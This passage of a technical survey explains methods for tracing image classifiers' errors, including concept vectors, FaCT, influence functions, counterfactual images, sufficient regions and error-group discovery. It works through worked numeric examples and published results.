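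| SEAMS | Membership of a small region that preserves the output | Gradients; 2,000 optimisation steps | Output to preserve; size penalty; replacement content |
| Attention rollout | Estimated flow of information from a patch to the class token | Attention weights; one forward pass | How to combine parallel attention operations |
| Relevance propagation for transformers | Positive relevance of a patch to one class | Access to all layers; one backward pass | Class; propagation rules |

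## What do concepts, training examples and altered images add to heat maps?

A heat map shows where the evidence for a class score lies, but not what the network detected there. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon that an ImageNet classifier labelled "shovel". If the map is bright over the astronaut's legs, the network may have responded to the colour of the suit, its folds or its resemblance to some other garment. Other kinds of explanation supply some of this missing information by naming features, pointing to training images, altering the classified image, or finding the parts of it that are enough for the prediction.

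### Concepts

A concept is a feature that a person can name, such as stripes or snow, linked to a pattern inside the network. Most methods represent a concept as a direction in a layer's activations. If those activations differ consistently between pictures of striped objects and other pictures, that difference is the direction for "striped".

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced TCAV, short for testing with concept activation vectors. The user chooses the concept, and the method measures how sensitive a class score is to it:

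1. Collect pictures that show the concept and a set of random pictures. Some of the original experiments used only 30 concept pictures.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activities at one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets. The concept vector *v* is the direction at right angles to the boundary, pointing towards the concept pictures.
4. For each picture of the class under study, calculate how fast the class score rises as the activities move along *v*.

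The rate in step 4 is

$$S(x) = \nabla_a f_c(a(x)) \cdot v$$

where a(x) is the list of activities and ∇_a f_c is the gradient of the class score with respect to them. In a layer with two activities, a gradient of (2, −1) and a concept vector of (0.6, 0.8) give 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so a small step towards the concept would raise the score. The TCAV score is the share of the class's pictures for which S(x) is positive. If this holds for 90 of 100 zebra pictures, "striped" has a TCAV score of 0.9 for "zebra".

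Even a random set of pictures produces a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. In two widely used networks, the concepts that passed this test included red for fire engines and Siberian huskies for dogsleds.

TCAV is useful when someone already suspects that a spurious cue is causing an error. To investigate the "hummingbird" errors, a user could collect pictures of feeders without birds and test whether the feeder direction raises the "hummingbird" score. TCAV can't suggest a cue that the user hasn't thought of. Since S(x) is a gradient, saturation can also make it miss a feature. The example pictures may also add unintended associations. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by similarity to a "CEO" concept, the top three showed pinstripes,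 perhaps because of the suits in the example pictures. Similarly, a feeder vector learned from garden photographs might partly represent foliage. Researchers have also tested TCAV on cues they planted themselves, which is a stricter check than these examples.

CRAFT finds concepts without example sets. It starts from pictures that the network assigned to a class, whether or not the assignment was correct, so the features behind mistakes are included. The program cuts these pictures into crops, records the activities for each crop in a matrix *A*, and looks for two smaller matrices with no negative entries:

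$$A \approx U W^\top$$

Each column of *W* is a concept direction, and each row of *U* gives the amount of each concept in a crop. Because neither matrix has negative entries, CRAFT can only build a crop by adding concepts together, which tends to produce recognisable parts. It estimates each concept's importance with Sobol indices, varying the strengths of concepts instead of masking regions, and then draws a separate heat map for each concept.

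For the astronaut, the two most influential concepts were dirt, which is common in pictures of shovels, and what the researchers call "ski pants", which people wear to clear snow. This suggests that the network had learned the usual surroundings of shovels as well as their shape. The researchers named the concepts by interpreting the crops, though, and another person might describe them differently. If a concept is hard to interpret, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops that contain the most of it and repeats the factorisation at an earlier layer, where the network may still represent the concept's components separately. In a test of whether explanations help people predict a classifier's outputs, CRAFT improved predictions significantly in two of three scenarios.

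Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026), in *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, start with the names. A language model proposes 25 visual features for a class, and the picture-text model CLIP estimates how strongly each appears at each position in the pictures. The program uses these estimates as *U* and learns only *W* from the classifier's activities. On 500 ImageNet classes, the researchers deleted concepts in order of importance and measured the drop in performance, with higher scores for larger drops. Their method scored 0.902 and CRAFT 0.808, but FACE, which leaves its concepts unnamed, scored 0.939. When they let the program learn *U* as well, the score fell to 0.507, so the names affected which directions it found. Because the language model works from the class name, it may miss features that cause errors. If it doesn't propose "bird feeder" for "hummingbird", the method can't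 identify the feeder by name.

### FaCT: concepts inside the calculation

An ordinary network doesn't use the concepts that CRAFT extracts, so CRAFT has to estimate their importance. In *FaCT*, Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) instead combined a sparse autoencoder with a B-cos network to build classifiers whose scores depend only on concepts.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a layer's activities as a much longer list, most of which is zero, and then reconstructs the activities from it:

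$$u = \mathrm{ReLU}(W a), \qquad \hat{a} = V^\top u$$

Here *a* is the list of activities at one position in the picture, u_k is the strength of concept *k*, and *V* holds one direction per concept. Training adjusts *W* and *V* to make the reconstruction â close to *a*. The final FaCT models had 8,192 or 16,384 concepts, of which at most 16 to 64 could be active at one position. All classes share the same concepts. In FaCT, the later layers receive only the reconstruction, so information that the concepts don't capture can't reach the class scores.

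The other component, a B-cos network, has no added constants, and each layer multiplies its input by a matrix that depends on that input. For any one picture, the whole chain of layers therefore reduces to a single matrix, and each class score is an exact sum of contributions from the concepts:

$$f_c(x) = \sum_k C_k^{\,c}(x)$$

The strength of each concept is also an exact sum over the pixels, so each concept gets a detailed heat map with no need to choose a baseline. But removing a concept also changes the matrix, so removing one that contributes 2 may lower the score by more or less than 2.

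Parchami-Araghi and colleagues tested this by deleting concepts in order of importance, using eight images from each of 50 ImageNet classes. The class score fell faster when they ranked the concepts by FaCT's contributions than when they ranked the same concepts by gradients or Sobol indices. The advantage over Sobol indices may be somewhat inflated, because there were so many concepts that the researchers had to use fewer samples than CRAFT does.

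FaCT classified a basketball picture as "volleyball", and pixel maps for the two classes didn't make the reason clear. The researchers split both scores into concepts and showed six of the largest contributors. Four raised both scores: a ball, jerseys, a person in a sports shirt, and limbs. One other concept contributed only to "volleyball" and another only to "basketball". The pictures that activated the jersey concept most strongly came from both sports. This suggests that the model confused similar classes, which is hard to see from two heat maps that both highlight the players.

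The shared concepts explain why both scores were high, but not why "volleyball" won. That depends on the difference between the scores:

$$f_{\text{volleyball}} - f_{\text{basketball}} = \sum_k \big(C_k^{\text{volleyball}} - C_k^{\text{basketball}}\big)$$

When two class scores are compared, a ball that adds 4 to one and 2 to the other changes the difference between them by 2, while a jersey that adds 3 to both has no effect on it. FaCT makes it possible to subtract contributions in this way, but the published example gives each contribution as a percentage of the positive total for its own class, and such percentages can't simply be subtracted.

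When the researchers applied CRAFT to the same confusion in a ResNet-50, it produced a separate list of concepts for each class. Both lists seemed to include the floor of the court, but nothing linked the two floor concepts. FaCT's shared list avoids this problem, although its concepts still need names. The researchers used an automatic naming program and picked the best of its three suggestions for each concept. This gave "balls" and "jerseys" for two of the six, but "rugby" for the person in a sports shirt and "flexible" for the limbs.

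FaCT's accuracy on ImageNet was less than 3 percentage points below that of the B-cos networks it was built on. In a study with 38 volunteers, people found its concepts easier to interpret than the networks' individual channels, though some concepts remained unclear. FaCT's main limitation is that it explains only its own predictions. An engineer investigating an ordinary network's error would have to replace that network with FaCT, which might not make the same error.

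### Training examples

Concepts describe what a network responds to, but a network may label a tiger "tiger cat" because of bad labels in its training data. The direct way to measure the effect of one training picture is to retrain the network without it. This is impractical for a million pictures, so *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapts a shortcut from statistics.

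An influence function estimates how a prediction would change if one training picture counted slightly more or less. At the end of training, the gradients of the losses on all the training pictures should roughly cancel out. (The loss measures how badly the output fits a label.) Giving picture *i* a little extra weight ε upsets this balance, and the network's weights θ shift until it is restored:

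$$\frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla L_i$$

∇L_i is the gradient of the loss on picture *i*, and *H*, the Hessian, describes how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. Where the loss curves steeply, a small shift is enough. Multiplying by the gradient of the loss for the prediction under investigation gives the influence score. With the sign that Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, use for language models, it is

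$$I_i = \nabla L_{\hat{y}}(x)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L_i$$

where ŷ is the label that the model predicted. A positive score means that removing the training example should make the model less confident in this label. Suppose a network has a single weight, the two gradients are 3 and 4, and the curvature is 2. The score is 3 × 4 / 2 = 6. With 1,000 training pictures, removing this one would raise the loss for the predicted label by about 6/1,000, or 0.006.

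Scoring training images suits label errors because the evidence is in those images. For the tiger that a classifier labelled "tiger cat", the highest-scoring images should include tigers labelled "tiger cat", and a person can see at once that those labels are wrong.

The estimates are rough for deep networks. *H* has a row and a column for every weight, so programs approximate calculations with it, and training rarely ends at the exact minimum that the derivation assumes. Basu, You and Feizi (2019) also point out in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* that removing a group of examples can shift the weights so far that the estimate becomes inaccurate. This matters for "tiger cat", where nearly a quarter of the training pictures may show tigers. Removing any one of them would change little, because the network would still learn the same mistake from the others.

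Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, found influence functions disappointing in their own experiments. They note a known tendency for unusual or mislabelled pictures to rank highest for many different test pictures. This may help someone who is searching for bad labels, but it makes the ranking less specific to the error at hand. They used a simpler score, the cosine of the angle between two gradients:

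$$S = \cos\big(\nabla L_{\text{test}},\ \nabla L_{\text{train}}\big)$$

Bacha and George take both gradients with respect to the network's weights, using the correct label for the test picture. A positive score means a training step on the training picture would also help with the test picture, and a negative score means it would do harm. To find which pixels affect *S* most, they then take the gradient of *S* with respect to the training picture's pixels and smooth it with SmoothGrad, which produces a heat map of the training picture.

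When a network labelled a sheep "dog", the two most harmful training pictures were a dalmatian that resembled the sheep and a scene with both a dog and a sheep, in which the heat map highlighted the dog. These pictures suggest that similar appearance contributed to the error, but they don't show that the network would have been right without them.

A heat map of a misclassified picture cannot highlight a cue that the picture lacks. In another experiment, Bacha and George trained a network to distinguish sheep from cows and put a red square in the corner of the training pictures of sheep. The network learned to rely on the square and often labelled sheep without one as cows. For one such error, Grad-CAM highlighted mainly the sheep. The most influential training pictures were sheep with the square, and their heat maps highlighted the square. Tracing a prediction to regions of training pictures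 is therefore especially useful when a missing cue causes the error.

The researchers also checked the maps on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. For 1,000 pairs of a training and a test picture, they trained the network for one more step on the training picture with only some of its pixels kept. Keeping the 20% of pixels with the highest scores lowered the loss on the test picture by 0.078 on average, while keeping a random 20% raised it by 0.083. The maps therefore contain information about which pixels matter for a single step, but this test doesn't cover the many thousands of steps over which a network learns.

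### Counterfactual images

A counterfactual image is a version of a picture changed as little as possible to get a different prediction from the classifier. The difference between the two images is the explanation. For an error, the obvious target is the correct class. If a classifier labels bees on a feeder "hummingbird", the counterfactual might show the same scene with larger bees or without the feeder.

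Searching for the smallest change in the pixels usually gives a useless result, because adjustments too faint for a person to notice can change a network's output. A generative model keeps the search among realistic pictures. Its generator *G* is a network that turns a list of numbers *z*, called a code, into a picture. The program first finds a code that reproduces the original *x*, then adjusts it to minimise

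$$L\big(f(G(z)),\,t\big) + \lambda\, d\big(G(z),\,x\big)$$

The first term is small when the classifier *f* assigns the new picture to the target class *t*. The second grows with the distance *d* between the new picture and the original, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. If λ is too large, the picture barely changes and keeps its original label. If it is too small, the search may produce a typical bee picture that barely resembles the original.

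Diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise in many small steps, allow a similar search. The program adds noise to the original and then removes it, using the gradient of the target score to steer each step towards the new class. Adding more noise at the start allows larger changes.

These edits can change a shape or texture without hiding it, unlike the black boxes that Bennett and Min used on their ship pictures. They suit errors from spurious cues and from similar classes, because an edit can remove a background object or alter the detail that separates two breeds. They are less helpful for label errors. A counterfactual of the tiger would show how the classifier tells a tiger from a "tiger cat", but not that it learned the distinction from wrong labels. Engineers can also add counterfactual images to the training data to try to repair a classifier.

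Biases in the generator's training data can enter the explanation. If it learned mostly from pictures of bees on flowers, it may replace the feeder with a flower whenever it makes the bees more prominent. If the label then changes, the user can't tell whether the bees, the flower or the missing feeder was responsible. Making each change separately and running the classifier on each result can show which one changed the label. A generator may also be unable to draw the real cause. One trained on images without hospital markers might alter the lungs in a chest X-ray even if the classifier relied on the marker.

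Reconstruction can also mislead. The generator's copy of the original may lose small details, and if the copy already gets a different label, the later edit explains nothing. A basic check is to classify the copy before editing it. Even if the copy keeps the original label, a successful edit shows only one way to change that label, and another search might find a different one.

### Sufficient regions

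SEAMS finds one region sufficient to preserve a classifier's prediction. In *One Explanation is Not Enough*, Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) search for several such regions, because more than one may be sufficient on its own.

One method divides the picture into a 7-by-7 grid of patches and counts a set of patches as sufficient if it keeps at least 90% of the classifier's original probability for the predicted class. A search program starts with the highest-scoring patches from a heat map, adds one patch at a time, and continues with the most promising combinations. It then selects up to three of the resulting regions, choosing ones that overlap as little as possible.

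A Structured Attention Graph puts these regions at the top. Below each region, it shows versions with one patch removed and the classifier's confidence for each. It continues removing patches until the confidence falls below 40%. If removing a patch causes a large drop, that patch mattered in that combination. For the picture with two feeders, the graph could show each feeder as a separate sufficient region.

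Shitole and colleagues applied the search to a VGG network and ImageNet's validation images. About 80% of the images had a sufficient region of ten patches or fewer, roughly a fifth of the picture. They report an average of about two non-overlapping regions per image, but this is inconsistent with their finding that 79% of images had only one, which would imply an average close to 1.2. Either way, some images have several separate regions, and a single heat map is incomplete for those images.

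They also showed pairs of partly hidden pictures to 60 students and asked which picture the classifier would more confidently assign to the original class. Students with a graph answered 8.6 of 10 questions correctly on average, compared with 5.3 for students with Grad-CAM maps and 5 expected from guessing. The graphs took longer to read, and they had a built-in advantage because they display the classifier's confidence for other partly hidden versions of the same picture.

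Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025) criticise this definition of sufficiency in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*. If the original confidence is 0.4, a region needs only 90% of that, 0.36, to qualify, and another class could still score higher. This can't happen when the original confidence is above about 0.56, because 90% of it is then more than half of the total probability. Kelly and colleagues instead require the region to get the same top class as the whole picture, and they work with pixels rather than fixed patches. However, their definition accepts regions with very low confidence.

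In a comparison of 15 classifiers on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, the regions sufficient to produce a model's label averaged about 5% of the picture for the models that needed the least and 25% for those that needed the most. Among pictures with known labels, these regions were 2.6 percentage points larger for misclassified pictures than for correctly classified ones, a difference too small to identify individual errors. In one error, the best models labelled a grey fox "hyena". The sufficient regions covered the middle and rear of the body but left out the tail, whose black stripe and tip help people recognise the species. This fits a confusion between similar animals, but the regions don't show whether the models didn't use the tail or used it but gave it too little weight.

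In another picture, a ConvNeXt model and an EVA model had sufficient regions of similar size and position, yet one output "television" and the other "home theater". Similar regions can thus support different labels in different models. Shitole and colleagues also found smaller sufficient regions when the rest of the picture was blurred than when it was blacked out.

### Sufficient and necessary concepts

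*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea of sufficiency to concepts. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of concepts that preserves the prediction when the program erases all the others on its list. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set whose erasure changes the prediction. "Minimal" means that every concept in the set is needed. For one set of ship pictures, "harbour" alone was an abductive explanation.

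The program gets its concept directions from CLIP's text encoder and uses a linear mapping to connect them to the classifier's own activities. In the simplest case, erasing a concept with direction *c* of length 1 from a list of activities *a* means subtracting the part of *a* that lies along *c*:

$$a' = a - (c \cdot a)\,c$$

When concepts are related, the calculation has to keep the strengths of the unedited ones as constant as possible, and the researchers compare three ways to do this. The program then passes the edited activities through the last part of the classifier and checks the label. Unlike TCAV's gradient, this tests the effect of a large change, and it can show that two concepts matter only in combination.

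Testing every combination of 150 to 300 concepts is impossible. The researchers therefore assume that restoring an erased concept never turns the classifier away from its original prediction, which lets the program check a set with one run. Their experiments support this assumption, but it is less natural for errors. If the program has erased most concepts from the grey fox and the label is still "hyena", restoring the tail concept might well change the label to "fox".

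A single picture can have hundreds or thousands of these explanations, so Canizales and colleagues count how often each one occurs among pictures with the same error, such as trucks that a classifier failed to recognise. In the four groups they examined most closely, two of correct predictions and two of errors, five or fewer explanations from at least one erasure method covered every picture. Explanations with one or two concepts usually applied to the most pictures.

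Some common explanations were strange. For satellite pictures of seas or lakes that CLIP labelled "forest", one of the five most widely applicable sets of concepts was smoke, rat and duck. The classifier may have relied on irrelevant features, but the directions for these words may also have captured something else in the pictures, such as a colour or texture. In a contrastive explanation, erasing the concepts only has to change the label, so the new label may also be wrong.

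## How are explanations used to trace a wrong prediction to its cause?

Tracing an error starts with checking the reference label. If the label is wrong, as for the suspension bridge labelled "pier", the classifier may not have made a mistake. If the prediction is wrong, explanations of that image can suggest a cause, and explanations of many images can show whether the same cause might account for other errors. In both cases, the proposed cause is a hypothesis that still needs to be tested.

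### The predicted class, the true class and the gap

An error involves at least two class scores, one for the predicted class *p* and one for the true class *t*. In a network whose final layer adds up weighted features, the gap between them is

$$f_p - f_t = \sum_j (w_{pj} - w_{tj})\,\phi_j + (b_p - b_t)$$

Suppose three features are active in the picture of bees on a feeder. The feeder adds 4 to the "hummingbird" score and 1 to the "bee" score, wings add 3 to both, and yellow stripes add 2 to "bee" only. "Hummingbird" scores higher, 7 to 6.

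An explanation of the predicted class would attribute 4 to the feeder and 3 to the wings. These values are correct for the "hummingbird" score, but they make the wings look partly responsible for the error even though the wings raised both classes' scores, like the jerseys in FaCT's basketball picture.

An explanation of the true class shows whether the network detected any evidence for it. Here the network detected wings and stripes, so the bees were probably visible enough. If the stripes had contributed no evidence, a better hypothesis would be that the bees were too small or blurred, or that the network had never learned to use stripes.

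In the gap between the "hummingbird" and "bee" scores, the wings cancel out, the feeder adds 3 and the stripes subtract 2. The feeder put "hummingbird" ahead, and without it "bee" would have won by 5 to 3. Subtracting the feeder's contribution gives the right result only because the features in this example don't affect each other.

The gap also determines how much more probable one class is than the other. Under softmax, a gap of 1 makes "hummingbird" about 2.7 times as probable as "bee", regardless of the other classes' scores.

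For signed gradients, Integrated Gradients with a fixed baseline and exact Shapley values, subtracting one class's map from the other's gives a map of the gap between their scores. Grad-CAM replaces negative values with zero, so the user has to subtract before that step. For example, a position that adds 1 to "hummingbird" and −2 to "bee" contributes 3 to the gap, but subtracting the finished maps gives 1. Scaling both maps to the same range before subtracting, as Smilkov and colleagues did, also loses information, because very weak evidence for the true class then looks as bright as strong evidence for the predicted one.

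### Maps that look the same for both classes

Comparing the maps for two classes helps only if the method can produce different maps for them. Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025) tested this in *CASE* for Grad-CAM and four related methods on four convolutional networks. They sampled 1,000 validation images per network, kept those the network classified correctly, and computed one map for the top class and one for the runner-up. They then measured the share of the top 5% of pixels that the two maps had in common, and tested whether the median overlap was below 50%.

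On ImageNet, Grad-CAM passed only on DenseNet-201, as did Ablation-CAM, which weights each channel by how far the score falls without it. LayerCAM passed on two networks, and Grad-CAM++ and Score-CAM on three. For ResNet-50, every method except Score-CAM had a p-value that rounded to 1, so their median overlaps were almost certainly above half. The threshold is also lenient. Two random selections of 5% of the pixels would overlap by about 5%, so a method could pass with nearly ten times the overlap expected by chance.

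Even the good results for DenseNet depended on which layer the maps came from. Williamson and colleagues first took the maps from the last convolutional layer, where fewer than 20 channels were active for a typical class. When they switched to the normalisation layer just before the classifier, where nearly all channels were active, Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, LayerCAM and Ablation-CAM all failed.

Some of this overlap may be faithful, because the runner-up is often a similar class, and a dog's head can support both "terrier" and "poodle". Two identical maps would then correctly show where the evidence lies but not explain why the classifier chose one breed over the other. The measure is also crude for coarse maps. On a 7 by 7 grid, the top 5% of pixels cover about two and a half cells, so the result depends on whether the same two or three cells rank highest in both maps.

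CASE, the researchers' own method, modifies Grad-CAM to remove evidence that several classes share. It takes the gradient γ_u of the target class's score at the chosen layer, and the average gradient γ̄ of the three classes that the network most often confuses with the target. It then removes the part of γ_u that points along γ̄:

$$\gamma_u^{\perp} = \gamma_u - \frac{\gamma_u \cdot \bar\gamma}{\lVert\bar\gamma\rVert^2}\,\bar\gamma$$

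The new gradient passed the overlap test on all four networks and on both DenseNet layers. But a CASE map does not show the gap. With γ_u = (3, 1) and γ̄ = (2, 0), subtraction gives (1, 1), while CASE gives (0, 1), discarding the first channel even though it favours the target class.

Hiding the 5% of pixels that each method ranked highest gave mixed results. On ResNet-50, the network's confidence fell by an average of 0.141 with CASE and 0.136 with Grad-CAM, but the difference was not significant. On VGG-19, it fell by 0.132 with CASE and 0.154 with LayerCAM. The pixels that distinguish two classes are not always the ones that affect the prediction most.

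The study left out misclassified images, so applying it to errors is an inference, though a reasonable one. If a Grad-CAM map for "hummingbird" is bright on the feeder, an engineer should look at the "bee" map before blaming the feeder. If both maps are bright there, they give little reason to think that the network relied on a spurious cue rather than that Grad-CAM failed to separate the classes. The true class is the natural one to contrast with a wrong prediction, but CASE's automatic choice may miss it if the network rarely makes that particular mistake.

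### Following competing evidence through the layers

Two different maps still leave out the steps between the pixels and the wrong class. Kim, Han and Kwak (2026), in *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, trace these steps in a ResNet-50 with a graph of concepts:

1. At each layer, cluster the activities from many pictures and treat the centre of each cluster as a concept.
2. Describe the activities at each position in the picture under study as a sum of a few concepts.
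3. Keep the concepts that contribute most to the class score.
4. Use Integrated Gradients to estimate how much each concept contributes to the concepts in a later layer.

The researchers then name each concept from the image regions that activate it most clearly. To check step 4, they deleted concepts from 100 images in order of estimated contribution. The later concept weakened faster when they estimated contributions with Integrated Gradients than with the other attribution methods they tried.

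In one example, the network labelled a picture of a tiger cat "boxer", a breed of dog. In the graph, the lower half of the picture activated concepts such as "striped feline legs" and "striped cat face", which led to both "tiger cat" and "tiger". The upper half activated boxer concepts, which led to "boxer". This suggests that the network detected the striped cat but something in the upper half outweighed it, a more specific hypothesis than a general likeness between cats and dogs.

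The graph doesn't identify that something. "Boxer dog" names a cluster whose typical examples show boxers, so the cluster could represent a face shape, a colour or a fold of skin. Training labels could also have contributed, because the tigers among the "tiger cat" training images might have weakened the link between domestic cats and that class. A graph of the finished network can't show this. Kim and colleagues report no test in which they covered the upper half or deleted the boxer concepts to see whether the network would then predict "tiger cat".

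Their other example shows how easily someone could misread such a graph. They altered a photograph of a border collie with an adversarial attack, which makes small, calculated changes to the pixels, and the network labelled it "sea slug". In the graph, ordinary concepts such as white fur and a wrinkle-like shape combined into a sea slug concept. A person who didn't know about the attack could conclude from this that the dog's coat just happened to resemble a sea slug.

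### Patterns that recur across many images

A cue that affects only some pictures is easy to miss when a person inspects heat maps one at a time. In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced Spectral Relevance Analysis to sort the maps automatically. The program computes an LRP map for each picture, shrinks it to a coarse grid and groups similar maps. A person then looks at examples from each group and tries to work out which cue the classifier used.

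The best-known result concerns a horse classifier trained on PASCAL VOC, an older collection of labelled photographs. One recurring pattern in its saliency maps was a bright spot on a copyright tag. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (Hinns and Martens, 2025) reports that about 20% of the horse training images had such a tag. A classifier that relies on the tag can label all of these images correctly, so a search limited to errors might never find the problem. Errors would appear later, on horses without the tag or on tagged pictures of something else.

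This kind of clustering depends heavily on position because the program treats each shrunken map as a list of numbers and compares the lists cell by cell. If one map has its whole score of 1 in the lower left cell and another has it in the lower right, the distance between them is √2. The distance would be the same for any other pair of different cells, so it doesn't reflect that both cells contain the same tag. Hinns and Martens point out that a mark that moves around would probably end up in several groups.

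Their alternative, Segment Attribution Tables, groups scores by what a region shows. A segmentation model outlines named parts of the picture, such as "eyes" or "watermark", and the program averages the heat map over each part:

$$\bar a_i = \frac{1}{Z_i}\sum_{p \in \text{segment } i} A_p$$

A_p is the score of pixel *p*, and Z_i is the number of pixels in the segment. The program takes the absolute value of each segment's average score, ranks the segments within each picture, and combines the results by name across all pictures.

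To test the tables, the researchers trained networks to tell horses from zebras and put watermarks in random corners of some zebra pictures. With watermarks on 15% or more of the zebra training images, the segment "watermark" clearly stood out. It took more watermarks for the problem to show in the networks' accuracy, which at 25% still differed by only 3.6 percentage points between test pictures with and without watermarks. In the most extreme case the difference was 50 points, because the network labelled every picture without a watermark "horse".

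The test favoured the tables because the researchers had put "watermark" on the list of 12 segments to look for, and every test picture used for the tables had one. With an unknown cue, someone would first have to think of it or use a segmentation model that finds it unprompted. The average also favours small, bright segments. A 100-pixel watermark with an average score of 0.0135 ranks above a 2,000-pixel mane with an average of 0.0051, even though their totals are 1.35 and 10.2. Because the scores are absolute values, a segment that counts against the predicted class can rank as high as one that supports it.

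Hinns and Martens also used photographs of actions that usually occur in one setting, such as climbing on rock walls. They compared a network trained on these photographs with one also trained on some from other settings. For climbing, diving and fishing, the second network gave more weight to the person and generally less to the rock or water. But "person" ranked first in only one of the six combinations of network and action. The second network's training also included extra cropping and flipping, so the added settings may not explain the whole difference.

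### Groups of errors

Heat maps of all the images can reveal a classifier's strategy, but engineers often want to start from the errors. An error group is a set of misclassified images that share a feature and probably a cause. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) looks for such groups in concept bottleneck models. These networks first estimate whether each concept in a named list is present, then compute the class from those estimates alone.

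CB-SLICE starts with the misclassified validation images and asks which concepts affect the output most. If ĉ_i is the estimated probability that concept *i* is present, its score is

$$T_i = (1-\hat c_i)\,D(\hat y_{c_i=0}\,\|\,\hat y) + \hat c_i\,D(\hat y_{c_i=1}\,\|\,\hat y)$$

Here ŷ is the original set of class probabilities, the subscripted versions are the probabilities after setting the concept to absent (0) or present (1), and *D* measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The program keeps the highest-scoring concepts for each true class. By this formula, a concept that the network estimates with complete certainty scores zero even if the estimate is wrong, so the filter favours concepts with uncertain estimates.

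The program then clusters the errors by their estimates for these concepts. It adjusts the groups so that membership also predicts the true concept labels and the network's estimates, which brings together pictures with the same concept mistakes. It then describes each group by the concepts that would most affect membership if changed.

The researchers tested the method on four datasets with known error groups. For each known group, they took the ten most typical pictures from the best-matching discovered group and counted how many belonged to the known group. The table shows the average share for jointly trained networks, alongside the result for Domino, an earlier method that groups pictures using a model of images and text.

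| Dataset | Known error groups | CB-SLICE | Domino |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Land birds on water; water birds on land | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| CelebA | Men with blond hair; women with heavy makeup | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| MetaShift | Cats outdoors; dogs indoors | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| MNIST-Sum | Pairs of 1s that aren't red; pairs of 2s | 1.00 | 0.41 |

Konforti and colleagues think their method did well partly because it clusters only errors, so correctly classified images can't blur the groups.

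The Waterbirds dataset consists of pictures of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, and most of the water birds in the training pictures appear on water. The network still classified about 80% of land birds on water correctly. In one group of errors, where it labeled land birds on lakes "water bird", it had also misjudged the birds as medium-sized. About 94% of pictures with the medium-size concept show water birds, and the share is close to 100% when there is also a lake. The background probably contributed, but it seems to have caused errors mainly when the network also misjudged the size.

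CB-SLICE can also separate two causes of error that a heat map would be unlikely to distinguish. In MNIST-Sum, where the network adds two handwritten digits, one group contained pictures in which it misclassified a 3 on the right as a 2, and this wrong concept made the sum wrong. In another group, the network got both concepts right, classifying each digit as a 1, but still got the sum wrong. About 90% of the pairs of 1s in the dataset were red, but the pairs in this group were other colours, and the part of the network that combines the concepts was trained on too few examples like them. Sensible remedies would be to add more varied 3s for the first group and more pairs of 1s in other colours for the second.

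The method needs concept labels, can't name a cause that is missing from the list and, like FaCT, doesn't explain an ordinary network directly.

Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, keep the ordinary network but compare it with two others. One learns the same task from data in which the suspected cue and the label are roughly unrelated. The other learns to predict the cue itself, such as the background in Waterbirds. For each picture, the researchers compute a heat map from all three networks, average it over the cells of a grid and rank the cells. Let *u* be the ranks for the network under study, *v* those for the cue network and *w* those for the less biased network. The shortcut alignment is

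$$\rho_{\text{shortcut}} = \mathrm{corr}\big(u - \hat u(w),\; v - \hat v(w)\big)$$

where û(w) and v̂(w) are the values that a straight-line fit predicts from *w*. It is high if the network under study resembles the cue network in ways that the less biased network doesn't explain. Swapping the roles of *v* and *w* gives the task alignment. The program records which cells support each alignment and uses matrix factorisation to sort the resulting maps into eight recurring patterns. A picture can belong partly to several patterns, so different shortcuts can emerge where one average map would blur them.

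The five datasets covered faces, birds, chest X-rays, tissue samples and skin lesions. In the X-rays, the suspected cue was the patient's sex. Shortcut patterns lay around the breast shadow or below the lungs, and task patterns lay on the lungs. To check whether the groups helped find errors, Achara and colleagues estimated each group's error rate on half of the test images and used those rates to rank the other half. The top 20% of images contained 31.5% to 73.8% of the errors, depending on the dataset and network.

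A simpler method, ranking images by task alignment and picking the lowest, found 34.5% to 79.5% of the errors and beat the groups in nine of ten comparisons. Picking the images with the highest shortcut alignment found only 17.1% to 36.7%, sometimes less than the 20% expected by chance. In these experiments, missing evidence for the task signaled errors better than the presence of a shortcut did. This is another reason to explain the true class as well as the predicted one.

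The method requires a suspected cue and labels for it. It works best when objects appear in similar places across images, as faces and lungs do, because it uses a fixed grid. The lists of risky images were only partly stable across separately trained networks, sharing 26% to 53% of their images, compared with about 20% for random lists.

### One striking image or a group of errors

Every photograph contains many features, and some will look suspicious by coincidence. A group of misclassified pictures, unlike a single one, can show whether a feature is more common among errors than elsewhere. Suppose that 750 of 1,000 pictures show a lake, as do 30 of the 40 that are misclassified. The error rate is then 4% with or without a lake, so lakes do not explain the errors.

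Averaging over a group also reduces random noise in the maps, but it doesn't remove a fault that affects every map in the same way. If Grad-CAM can't separate two classes in a given network, averaging more Grad-CAM maps won't help. Clustering can mislead because the program returns groups whether or not they have a common cause, and a person can think of a plausible cause for many of them. One way to guard against this is to estimate a group's error rate on one half of the data and check it on the other, as Achara and colleagues did.

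Choosing images by eye can make a coincidence look like a pattern. Suppose each heat map independently has a 5% chance of being bright on the background by coincidence. Among 100 errors, the chance of at least one such map is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. Someone looking for a map that suggests the classifier relies on the background will therefore almost certainly find one, even if the classifier does not.

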